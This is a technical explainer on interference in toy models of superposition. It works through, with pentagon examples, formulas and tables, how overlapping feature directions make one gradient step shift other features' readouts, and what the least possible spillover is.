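# Interference in toy models of superposition and what it implies for gradient updates

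## Features, overlapping directions and the toy model

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, the activations of its layers. Researchers who try to explain trained networks usually describe those activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, that the network represents with a strength that varies from input to input. A large network seems to represent many more features than any one of its layers has numbers, so the features have to share those numbers. This raises the question of what else changes when a training step strengthens one feature.

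Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Spectral Superposition* that features compete for the same directions, so "modifying one inevitably perturbs others". They note that when researchers push a language model's activations along the direction of one concept, other concepts often shift too. Their claim that this is inevitable is hard to check in a large model, because nobody has a full list of its features, but much easier to check in a model small enough to solve by hand. The usual choice is the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard.

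### Vectors, dot products and gradient steps

A vector is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. A layer with m numbers corresponds to a space of m dimensions, so a layer with two numbers corresponds to a plane. Elhage and colleagues represent each feature i with its own arrow, the feature direction W_i. The state of the layer is the sum of the active features' arrows, each scaled by that feature's strength.

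The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular vectors. If a layer stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, meaning that their dot products are not zero. This arrangement is called superposition.

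Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A loss function scores how wrong the outputs are, and the gradient records, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step then moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss in that weight)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The step acts on weights. Its effect on what the network reports about any particular feature depends on which weights that report uses, and in superposition the reports of different features draw on the same few dimensions.

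### The toy model

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature strengths. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The activation probability p = 1 − S is how often the feature is non-zero. The model squeezes these n numbers into a hidden layer h of only m numbers and then tries to get them back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

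W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction W_i. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the model writes each feature in and reads it out along the same direction (tied weights). The bias b adds a constant to each output. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also studied a linear version without the ReLU as a baseline.

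The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, added up over features and inputs:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The factor I_i is the importance of feature i, which sets how much errors in that feature count towards the loss. It reflects that some features matter more to a task than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful in an image classifier that must distinguish many dog breeds.

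Almost everything that follows depends on one table of numbers, the overlap matrix G = WᵀW. Its entry G_ij is the dot product of W_i and W_j, which is the overlap between features i and j, and its diagonal entry G_ii is the squared length of W_i. In these terms the readout of feature i, the value that the model recovers for it, is

x′_i = ReLU( G_ii x_i + Σ_(j≠i) G_ij x_j + b_i )

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) splits the readout in the same way. G_ii x_i is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from other active features. Feature j contributes to the interference only if it overlaps with i and is active on the same input. The overlap can be positive or negative. Because the weights are tied, it is also symmetric, so j adds as much to the readout of i per unit of strength as i adds to the readout of j.

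### One input on a pentagon

In this example, the model has five features and a hidden layer of two numbers. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length one pointing at a corner of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Arrows two corners apart are separated by 144° and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The bias is zero for now. The table shows two inputs passing through the model. In the first, only feature 1 is active, at full strength. In the second, feature 3 is also active, at half strength.

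| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Feature 1 alone: before ReLU | Feature 1 alone: readout | Features 1 and 3: before ReLU | Features 1 and 3: readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.309 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.655 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.095 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its readout (its own response) is exactly right. The features at the two far corners receive strong negative interference, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct readout for an absent feature. Only the two neighbouring features are wrong, with readouts of 0.309 instead of zero.

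The result is much worse when both features are active. Feature 3 is present at half strength, but its readout combines a signal of 0.5 with interference of −0.809. The sum is −0.309, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the feature disappears from the output. Feature 2 is absent from the input, but its arrow lies between the two active ones, so its readout includes interference of 0.309 from one and 0.155 from the other. The total, 0.464, is not far below the readout of feature 1.

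A negative bias can remove the interference when only one feature is active. Suppose every arrow is lengthened until its squared length is 1.447, and every bias is set to −0.447. When one feature is active at full strength, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0.309 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0. However, the model reproduces weaker inputs less accurately. At half strength the feature's output is 0.276 instead of 0.5, and below a strength of 0.309 its output is 0. In the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training, the biases were only slightly negative, with the arrow lengths adjusted to compensate, which suggests that the best compromise removes only some of the positive interference.

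### Representing more against interfering more

Why would training ever produce such an arrangement, when two of the five features could have had a clean dimension each? The linear version is the place to start. For independent features with equal variance, its loss is, up to a constant factor,

L ∝ Σ_i I_i (1 − G_ii)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j G_ij²

Elhage and colleagues call the two sums "feature benefit" and "interference". The feature-benefit sum falls as more features get a full-length arrow, and the interference sum grows with every overlap.

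Suppose all five importances are 1. Giving two features perpendicular arrows and dropping the other three produces a loss of 3. The unit pentagon drops nothing, but its squared overlaps add up to 7.5, the minimum for five unit arrows in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the general minimum for n unit arrows in m dimensions as n(n − m)/m. If the pentagon's arrows are shortened to a squared length of 0.4, the dropped signal contributes 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 to the loss and the interference contributes 0.4² × 7.5 = 1.2. The total is 3, the same as when three features are dropped.

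The pentagon can at best match the loss of the clean arrangement, and only if the model outputs every feature at 40% of its strength. This is because a linear map through two dimensions can preserve only two independent directions of variation among the five features, however the arrows are arranged. When the features differ in importance, the loss is lowest when the model gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained linear models with 20 features and five dimensions. Superposition never gives the linear model a lower loss, at least while features are independent.

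The ReLU changes the accounting, because negative interference on an absent feature no longer costs anything. In the pentagon with feature 1 alone at full strength, the squared interference on the other four readouts adds up to 1.5 without the ReLU and to 0.191 with it. About 87% of the error came from the two negative overlaps, and it is gone. One can then compare three ways of storing the five features by adding up the squared error over the five inputs on which a single feature is fully active, with no bias:

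- two features with a dimension each, three dropped: 3
- four features in two antipodal pairs (arrows pointing in exactly opposite directions), one dropped: 1
- all five in a pentagon: 0.955

The pentagon performs slightly better even without the bias's help. This ranking is consistent with what Elhage and colleagues found when they trained a model to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four as antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

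Sparsity matters here because the ReLU makes negative overlap harmless only for absent features. When a feature is present, negative interference subtracts from its signal, as it did for feature 3 in the table. How often that happens depends on p. With five independent features and p = 0.05, no feature is active on 77.4% of inputs, exactly one on 20.4%, and two or more on 2.3%. Nine out of ten inputs with any active features therefore have exactly one, which is the case the ReLU handles well. That share falls to zero if every feature is always active.

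Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case exactly. Two features, each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension, in directions +1 and −1. The hidden layer holds their difference, and the ReLU readout is perfect unless both are active, when they cancel and both readouts are 0. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as 0 gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer. No linear readout of the shared dimension can account for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. No decoder can tell the input with both features active from the empty input, because the hidden layer is 0 for both.

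The same balance appears at a scale closer to that of real networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on an average input. In narrow hidden layers, the features split into two groups, one with arrows of substantial length and one with almost none, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the layer widened, more features gained substantial arrows, until all 10,000 had one. Their explanation is that leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width, while the interference from keeping it falls as the layer widens. The represented features outnumbered the dimensions at every width they tried, so superposition was present throughout, to varying extents.

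### What the model leaves out

In the toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can read their directions from W. In a trained language model, researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions from activations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An overlap measured between two estimated directions is therefore weaker evidence than an entry of G.

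The model also assumes that one direction and one strength are enough to describe a feature. Some things that language models represent do not fit this description. For example, the days of the week can occupy a shared subspace that reflects their cyclic order. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish such structural interference, where features overlap because of how they are related, from incidental interference, where unrelated features are packed together to save room. The basic toy model contains only incidental interference.

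The toy model's features are also independent by default, unlike real features. Prieto and colleagues trained the same architecture on which words occur together in Wikipedia text and found that interference between correlated features can help. For example, the presence of "December" contributes to a correct readout of "Christmas". Interference is therefore not always a cost, and the argument about linear models above is limited because it requires independent features.

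The basic toy model only stores and returns its inputs, whereas the layers of a real network also compute new features from old ones. Several outside groups, including researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, reproduced the model's central results, so there is little doubt about how it behaves. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably generalise to real networks, but were much less sure that their findings on geometry and learning dynamics would.

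## Calculating what one gradient step changes

The pentagon example calculated the model's readouts with fixed weights. A gradient step changes the weights, and the same arithmetic gives the resulting change in each readout. The responses form a grid with one row per output and one column per feature. The entry in row k and column j is the readout of feature k when feature j alone is active at full strength. Own responses lie on the diagonal and cross-responses everywhere else. For the tied model without biases, the grid before the ReLU is the overlap matrix G.

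The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose the response to train, meaning an output, an input and a target value.
2. Choose which weights may move, and hold the others fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss in the free weights and take the step.
4. Recompute every response in the grid, including those that played no part in the loss.

We train feature i's own response. Only feature i is active, at strength 1, and until stated otherwise the loss includes only output i. The error e is the target minus the current readout. The importance is 1, and η absorbs the factor of 2 from differentiating the square. A feature with a perfect readout has e = 0 and produces no step, so strengthening its response further requires a target above the feature's true strength.

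### Three kinds of spillover

Suppose an image model has a feature for dogs and a feature for wolves, with overlapping directions, and a step raises the dog output on pictures of dogs. Spillover can then appear in three places:

- **Another output when the trained feature is active.** On a picture of a dog, the wolf output changes. These entries share a column of the grid with the trained response.
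- **The trained output when another feature is active.** On a picture of a wolf, the dog output changes. These entries share a row with the trained response.
- **Another feature's own response.** On a picture of a wolf, the wolf output changes. These are the other entries on the diagonal.

After training, a test set of only dog pictures can reveal changes in the column, but it won't show whether the model has started to report dogs when it sees wolves. The remaining entries of the grid, such as the wolf output on a picture of a fox, can change too, though fewer kinds of step change them.

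### One formula for every response

Write A for the trained response and B for any other. The step moves the weights by ηe times the gradient of A. For a small step, B changes by the dot product of that movement with B's own gradient:

change in B ≈ η e × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The approximation leaves out terms in η². Two responses are coupled to the extent that the same weight changes increase both. The coupling is symmetric, so per unit of error, training A changes B as much as training B changes A.

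This is a simple case of a formula that researchers use for full-sized networks. Ren, Guo and Sutherland derived the one-step formula for classifiers in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022). In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), Ren and Sutherland use the term "learning dynamics" for how training on one example influences predictions on others. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the formula's three factors as prediction gap, similarity and normalisation. The prediction gap corresponds to e. The similarity factor, technically called the empirical neural tangent kernel, collects the dot products of gradients.

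The normalisation factor has no counterpart in the toy model. It arises because a classifier, or a language model choosing its next word, converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing language models' refusals of harmless requests, writes out the factor, which subtracts the average change in the scores, weighted by the current probabilities, from each log-probability. Suppose a step raises only one output's score, by 0.1, and that output has a probability of 0.5. Its log-probability rises by about 0.05, and that of every other output falls by about 0.05. The other outputs' probabilities change even though their scores do not, so a shift in a language model's probabilities is not by itself a sign of superposition.

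Recomputing the responses, instead of relying on the formula alone, also accounts for changes in the kernel. *Better Supervisory Signals* notes that the kernel generally changes during training, though it stays almost constant in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates. In the toy model, it changes at every step whenever the gradients depend on the updated weights. The model is small enough that computing the exact responses takes negligible extra time.

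### The result depends on which weights move

For the moment, let the model write and read with separate weights. It writes feature j along W_j and reads output k with a readout vector r_k. A hidden bias c adds a constant vector to the hidden layer:

h = Σ_j x_j W_j + c

readout of k = r_k · h + b_k

The bias c starts at zero, and the ReLU can wait until later. All W and r vectors have length one unless stated otherwise.

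If the step updates only the readout weights, it adds ηeW_i to r_i, because the gradient of output i in r_i is the hidden layer, which equals W_i on this input. When only feature j is active, this changes output i by ηe(W_i · W_j). The other outputs don't change, because their readout vectors haven't changed.

When the step updates only the input weights, W_i is the only feature direction with a non-zero gradient, because no other feature is active. That gradient is r_i, and the step adds ηe r_i to W_i. This changes output j by ηe(r_i · r_j), but only on inputs where feature i is active. In the image model, the wolf output would change for dog pictures but not for pictures of a wolf alone.

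**A hidden bias.** The gradient is again r_i, but the bias contributes to the hidden layer on every input, even the empty one, so output j always changes by ηe(r_i · r_j). The trained output, the one for dogs, always rises by the full ηe. This part of the spillover does not depend on overlap.

**A matrix between two superposed layers.** Let a matrix A carry the first hidden layer to a second one, so that the readout of k is r_k · (Ah). The feature directions W_j now belong to the first layer and the readout vectors r_k to the second. The gradient of output i in A is a table of products, each entry of r_i times each entry of W_i. After the step, the response of output k to feature j has changed by

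ηe (r_k · r_i)(W_i · W_j)

The new part of the matrix changes an output in proportion to the product of two overlaps, the input's with W_i and the output's with r_i. If both overlaps are 0.1, feature j's own response moves by only 0.01 for each unit that the trained response gains. The cross-responses move more. When feature i is active, the input's overlap is W_i · W_i = 1, so output j moves by 0.1. Output i also moves by 0.1 when feature j is active, because one of the two overlaps is again 1.

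The table gives all these changes as multiples of ηe. Its last row, for tied weights, anticipates the derivation below.

| Weights that move | Trained response | Output j, only i active | Output i, only j active | Own response of j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout vectors | 1 | 0 | W_i · W_j | 0 |
| Input weights | 1 | r_i · r_j | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden bias | 1 | r_i · r_j | 1 | r_i · r_j |
| Matrix between layers | 1 | r_i · r_j | W_i · W_j | (r_i · r_j)(W_i · W_j) |
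| Tied weights | 4 | 2 W_i · W_j | 2 W_i · W_j | 0 |

Most weights in a deep network sit between two hidden layers, so the fourth row is probably the most relevant one for large models. Multiplying the overlaps from the two layers nearly eliminates small ones but leaves large ones substantial. If both layers held their features in the same unit pentagon, a step that raised feature 1's own response by one unit would raise each neighbour's response by 0.095 and each far feature's response by 0.655. The far features' responses rise because their overlaps with feature 1 are negative in both layers, which makes the product positive. When the two layers arrange the features differently, the product can have either sign.

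The table also shows that current cross-responses do not reliably predict spillover. Shi and colleagues point out that a separately chosen readout can respond differently to the same representation. For example, the features W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, but the readout vectors r_1 = (1, −0.75) and r_2 = (0, 1.25) recover both. Each own response is 1 and each cross-response is 0, so there is no interference. Training the readout weights of output 1 with ηe = 0.1 changes r_1 to (1.1, −0.75), and output 1 then responds to feature 2 with 0.66 − 0.6 = 0.06. This is 0.1 times the overlap, because the step added 0.1 W_1 to r_1 without changing the second component, which had cancelled the original overlap.

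Training the input weights of the same model has the opposite effect. The readout vectors have a dot product of −0.94, so when feature 1 is active, output 2 falls to −0.094, while feature 1's response rises by 0.156. Which responses change, and in which direction, therefore depends on which weights are trained to strengthen the feature.

### Tied weights

In the toy model, r_i and W_i are the same vector. The own response of feature i is W_i · W_i, and its gradient is 2W_i, so the step is

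new W_i = (1 + 2ηe) W_i

Feature 1's arrow gets longer but keeps its direction, and no other arrow moves. On the unit pentagon, a target of 1.25 gives an error of 0.25, and with η = 0.1 the arrow lengthens by 5%. Feature 1's own response goes from 1 to 1.05² = 1.1025. Its cross-responses with the two neighbours go from 0.309 to 0.3245, and those with the two far features go from −0.809 to −0.849 (before the ReLU). Because G is symmetric, each cross-response change appears twice, once in another output when feature 1 is active and once in output 1 when the other feature is active. The rest of the grid stays the same, including the other features' own responses of 1.

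In general, if the arrow lengthens by a fraction δ, the own response gains 2δ + δ² and a cross-response gains δ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The spillover per unit gained is therefore

cos θ / (2 + δ)

For small steps, this ratio is half the cosine. In the example it is 0.0155 / 0.1025 = 0.151, close to half of 0.309, which is 0.1545. The half appears because W_i enters its own response twice but each cross-response only once. Training the readout alone gives the full cosine in the row and nothing in the column, while the tied step gives half the cosine in each. If the arrows differ in length, the ratio is also scaled by the length of W_j over the length of W_i, so long neighbours receive more spillover than short ones.

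The step strengthens feature 1 and makes it slightly easier to tell apart from its neighbours, but it makes feature 2 harder to read. At output 1, interference from a neighbour at full strength falls from 30.9% to 29.4% of the output's response to its own feature. At output 2, interference from feature 1 rises from 30.9% to 32.4% of the output's response to feature 2. A test of that response alone would miss the change, because the response itself stays the same.

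Gradient descent tends to make the input and readout weights similar even when the model doesn't tie them. In the untied model, training the readout adds a multiple of W_i to r_i, and training the input weights adds the same multiple of r_i to W_i. If both are trained together, their difference r_i − W_i is multiplied by 1 − ηe at each step and shrinks, while their sum is multiplied by 1 + ηe and grows. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report by Lecomte and colleagues, uses this effect to justify its own tied model. It argues that the two sets of weights end up almost identical as long as they start small or training includes some weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). The argument applies to models trained to reconstruct their inputs, and gives no reason for the input and output weights of an arbitrary layer to match.

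### When the loss also scores the other outputs

The step so far came from a loss that scored a single output. The toy model's usual loss scores all of them, and when only feature i is active the target for every other output is zero. With tied weights, the step then becomes

change in W_i = η (2e W_i − Σ_j G_ij W_j)

change in W_j = −η G_ij W_i

where j runs over the other features whose readouts are above zero. The first term in the first line is the lengthening from before. The remaining terms push W_i and its neighbours apart. Applied to the same pentagon, with the same target, learning rate and zero biases, the two losses give these results:

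| Response | Before | Loss scores output 1 only | Loss scores all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own response of feature 1 | 1 | 1.1025 | 1.063 |
| Outputs 2 and 5, only feature 1 active | 0.309 | 0.3245 | 0.287 |
| Own responses of features 2 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
| Output 3, only feature 2 active | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.334 |

When the loss includes the other outputs, the neighbours' cross-responses fall instead of rising, but feature 1 gains only about 60% as much. The neighbours' own responses drop by almost 2%, because moving W_2 away from W_1 also shortens it. W_2 also moves towards W_3, so those two features interfere more. The loss does not penalise either change because it is computed on a single input, in which features 2 and 3 are absent. In ordinary training, other inputs would correct for this.

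Scoring the other outputs does not guarantee that their cross-responses fall, either. On the pentagon, the first-order change in a neighbour's cross-response is 0.309η(2e − 1.191), which is positive whenever e is above about 0.6, because the lengthening then outweighs the push apart.

*Incidental polysemanticity* splits the gradient in much the same way. Lecomte and colleagues trained a tied ReLU model without biases on one active feature at a time. The loss covered every output and included a penalty on hidden activations. They describe three forces on each feature direction: "feature benefit" pushes its length towards one, "interference" pushes it away from other features' directions that are less than 90° away, and the penalty shrinks its weights. Positive overlaps between random starting directions tend to decay exponentially. A negative overlap produces no force because the ReLU removes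 its effect on the loss.

As a result, some features ended up sharing a neuron with opposite signs even when the hidden layer had ample room for every feature. Overlap can therefore persist when it is unnecessary, and a later step that strengthens one of the two features will still affect the other. A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on the features never being active together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features would rarely be active together in practice, but agreed that testing how much this matters would be good.

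### What the ReLU blocks and what it hides

The ReLU has a slope of 1 above zero and 0 below. If the trained output's value before the ReLU is negative, the gradient is zero for every weight, so no weight changes, however large the error. This was the case for feature 3 in the earlier pentagon table, where interference from feature 1 removed it from the output. Its error was 0.5, but training output 3 on that input would change nothing because the interference also removed the gradient that could restore the feature.

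A negative bias blocks weak inputs in the same way. In the earlier pentagon with longer arrows and biases of −0.447, trying to strengthen a feature on examples where its strength is below 0.309 has no effect.

A ReLU on an output that the loss does not score does not affect the gradient step, but it determines whether the resulting shift is visible. When feature 1's arrow lengthened by 5%, the values of the two far outputs before the ReLU went from −0.809 to −0.849, so both readouts stayed at 0. The shift becomes visible when features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength. The readout of feature 3 is then 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 before the step and 0.151 after it.

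A bias can also hide a positive shift if the shift is small enough. Suppose every bias in the pentagon with longer arrows is lowered slightly, to −0.48. With feature 1 active, a neighbour's value before the ReLU is then 0.447 − 0.48 = −0.033. Lengthening W_1 by 5% raises this value to −0.010, and the readout remains 0. Lengthening it by another 5% raises the value to 0.013, which appears in the readout. Someone who measured only the readouts would conclude that only the second step had a side effect, although both steps raised the neighbour's value before the ReLU by almost the same amount.

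### Interference weights

W and Wᵀ together connect every input feature to every output through a narrow hidden layer, so the entries of G can also be read as the weights of these connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses this view to study what superposition does to a network's weights. If two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition as well. Multiplying the actual weight matrices together recovers the feature-to-feature connections, or virtual weights. Many of these exist only because the features overlap, and Olah and colleagues call them interference weights. They affect the model's outputs, but they make the loss worse or at least do not improve it.

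Their first demonstration used the tied toy model with 100 features, 20 hidden dimensions and each feature active on 2% of inputs. They stopped training early because this matched patterns in a real language model more closely. To tell useful weights from interference weights, they set individual virtual weights to zero and measured the change in the loss. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This would be expected if interference weights depend on how each model happened to pack its features.

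In that model the useful weights were large enough to stand out. A second, harder model had separate input and output weights and had to approximate a sparse random table of connections among 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues did not find a version that kept all the properties they wanted once training had fully converged, and they describe the whole note as very preliminary.

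Spillover in the tied model occurs through interference weights. Lifting the model, as Olah and colleagues call it, would give every virtual weight its own adjustable number. On an input with only feature i active, a loss that scores output i would then have a gradient only for the weight from feature i to output i, so the step would have no spillover. In the compressed model, the 5% step multiplies every virtual weight between feature i and any other feature by 1.05, whether or not that weight is useful.

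Olah and colleagues state that further training of the lifted model removes interference weights, with three caveats. First, features are often not perfectly distinct, so the loss may be slightly lower if some interference weights remain, and removing them takes a small added penalty. Second, training more than one matrix of the lifted model may change the features themselves and use the extra capacity to create new superposition. Third, the model may also change in ways other than losing noise, by learning connections it had no room for before or restoring useful weights that compression had shrunk. They suggest learning which virtual weights to switch off instead. Their claim applies to the lifted model, which is impractically large for real networks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning updates the compressed model.

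Whether an overlap counts as interference also depends on the data. Correlated features can help each other's readouts, as Prieto and colleagues found with "December" and "Christmas". When they do, setting the connection between them to zero would raise the loss, so the test by loss would class the connection as useful. A step that strengthens it still changes another output, but that change need not be an error.

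Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) followed up on the toy result in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They rebuilt the harder model and could reproduce its behaviour reliably only by freezing the weights into the hidden layer. They then trained a method to rank the virtual weights by how much the model depends on them. It separated useful weights from interference far better than the simple measures Olah and colleagues had tried, such as a weight's size or how often its two features are active together. When they kept only the highest-ranked weights, the loss fell below that of the intact model, which supports the claim that the discarded weights were harmful.

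*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* extends the work to a one-layer transformer trained on text. Its 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" to a possible next fragment is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. However, other parts of the model reliably outweigh it, and its measured effect on the output probabilities is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN". Many virtual weights have little effect. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

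The spillover calculated along one path may therefore be much larger than the resulting change in the model's behavior. The measure of effect used in the tiny language model grows with the square of a weight. If a training step strengthened the connection from "IN" to "utions" by 5%, its effect would rise by about 10% but still be around a thousand times smaller than that of the strongest connections.

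## When other readouts must shift, and by how much

The spillover in the last section came from particular gradient steps. Someone who knew every feature direction might be able to design a change that strengthens one feature without affecting the others. For linear readouts, we can prove when such a change exists and find the minimum spillover when it doesn't.

### When one readout can move alone

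Suppose a change to the model adds a vector v to the hidden layer on some input. Before any ReLU, the readout of each feature k then changes by W_k · v. To raise the readout of feature i alone, v has to satisfy

W_i · v > 0, and W_j · v = 0 for every other feature j

Such a vector exists exactly when W_i lies outside the span of the other feature directions, that is, when no sum of scaled copies of those directions equals W_i.

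To see why, suppose W_i lies inside the span, so W_i = Σ_(j≠i) a_j W_j for some numbers a_j. Then W_i · v = Σ_(j≠i) a_j (W_j · v). If every other readout stays fixed, each term on the right is zero, so readout i stays fixed too. If W_i instead lies outside the span, it has a non-zero part u that is perpendicular to all the other directions. Adding u to the hidden layer changes no other readout but raises readout i by W_i · u, which equals the squared length of u.

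A feature with a dimension to itself always meets the condition. In the pentagon no feature does, because any two of the other arrows span the plane. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, some must fail the condition, but not necessarily all. For example, a three-dimensional layer could give one feature its own dimension and arrange five others as a pentagon in the remaining plane. Changing the readout of any feature in the pentagon would then shift at least one of the other four, while the sixth feature's readout could change without shifting any others.

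One readout can change without shifting another, even when their directions overlap. The directions W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.6, 0.8) from the last section overlap by 0.6, but neither is a multiple of the other. Adding v = (1, −0.75) to the hidden layer raises readout 1 by 1 and readout 2 by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This push has to be longer than one along W_1 (1.25 instead of 1), and an ordinary gradient step would push along W_1 instead. Methods that project the gradient, which a later section covers, use directions like v that leave other readouts unchanged.

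The condition also applies to training the readout weights. If a step adds a vector u to the readout vector of output i, that output changes by u · W_j when only feature j is active. The same proof applies, but the spillover is in the row of the response grid instead of the column. Raising the bias of output i also causes spillover, because it raises that output on every input.

In the tied model, suppose the arrows span the hidden layer and W_i lies in the span of the others. Then even moving all the arrows at once cannot raise feature i's own response without changing some other entry of G. Raising that response alone means adding a positive number to one diagonal entry, which would increase the rank of G (the number of independent directions among its columns) by one. But the rank is already m, the highest that arrows in m dimensions can give.

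### The least possible shift

When spillover is unavoidable, some changes still cause less of it than others. One way to measure it is the total squared shift, the sum of the squared changes in all the other readouts when readout i gains one unit. (For a gain of g, the total is g² times as large.) To calculate it, collect the other directions in the matrix

A = Σ_(j≠i) W_j W_jᵀ

where W_j W_jᵀ is the m-by-m table of products of the entries of W_j. The total squared shift that v causes is then vᵀAv. Assume that the other directions span the whole hidden layer, which makes A invertible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors A^(−1/2) W_i and A^(1/2) v, gives

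(W_i · v)² ≤ (W_iᵀ A⁻¹ W_i)(vᵀ A v)

Setting the gain W_i · v to 1 leaves

least total squared shift = 1 / (W_iᵀ A⁻¹ W_i)

and the change that achieves it is v = A⁻¹W_i / (W_iᵀ A⁻¹ W_i).

For example, suppose we add a third feature with direction W_3 = (0, 1) to the pair above. W_2 and W_3 span the plane, so readout 1 can no longer change alone. By the formula, the smallest possible total squared change in the other two readouts is 0.220. The push v = (1, −0.293) achieves this by spreading the change over both, raising readout 2 by 0.366 and lowering readout 3 by 0.293. Pushing along W_1 would leave readout 3 unchanged but raise readout 2 by 0.6, for a total squared change of 0.36.

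The least shifts of different features also constrain one another. Let c_i be the least total squared shift for feature i, with c_i = 0 for a feature that can change alone. Then 1/(1 + c_i) equals W_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W_i, and these terms sum to m over all the features. In the example, c is 0.220 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and 0.471 for feature 3, so the terms are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.68, which sum to 2, the number of dimensions. A feature that can change without affecting any other contributes 1 to the sum, so the terms for the other features must sum to m − 1.

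### Evenly spread directions and feature dimensionality

The formula simplifies when all the arrows have length one and point evenly in all directions, in the sense that the sum of W_j W_jᵀ over all n features is n/m times the identity matrix. Removing feature i from the sum gives A = (n/m)I − W_i W_iᵀ. Multiplying this by W_i gives (n/m − 1)W_i, so A⁻¹W_i = W_i/(n/m − 1), and

least total squared shift = n/m − 1

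The best direction to push the hidden layer is then W_i itself. A gradient step on the input weights already moves the hidden layer in this direction when the readout vector equals W_i.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a feature has by its feature dimensionality,

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where |W_i| is the length of W_i, Ŵ_i is the arrow of length one in the same direction, and the sum includes feature i itself. D_i is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 0 for one that the model does not represent. Pushing the hidden layer along W_i always costs a total squared shift of exactly 1/D_i − 1 per unit gained, whatever the arrow lengths. For evenly spread unit directions D_i = m/n, so this cost equals the minimum. In the example with three features D_1 is 0.735, which gives the 0.36 found for the push along W_1, compared with the minimum of 0.22. Feature dimensionality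 therefore tells us what the simple push costs, which in uneven arrangements can be more than necessary.

When Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on 400 equally important features with 30 hidden dimensions, the values of D_i clustered at a few fractions. Each fraction matched a regular shape with the feature directions at its corners. The table gives the formula's result for each shape. The square antiprism here is a cube with its top face twisted by 45°.

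| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Least total squared shift | Still visible after a ReLU, only feature i active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 3/2 | 0.19 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 5/3 | 0.26 |

In an opposite pair, raising one readout by one unit lowers the other by one unit. In the pentagon, raising one readout by one unit shifts the other four by their overlaps from the first section, and the squares of these shifts add up to 1.5.

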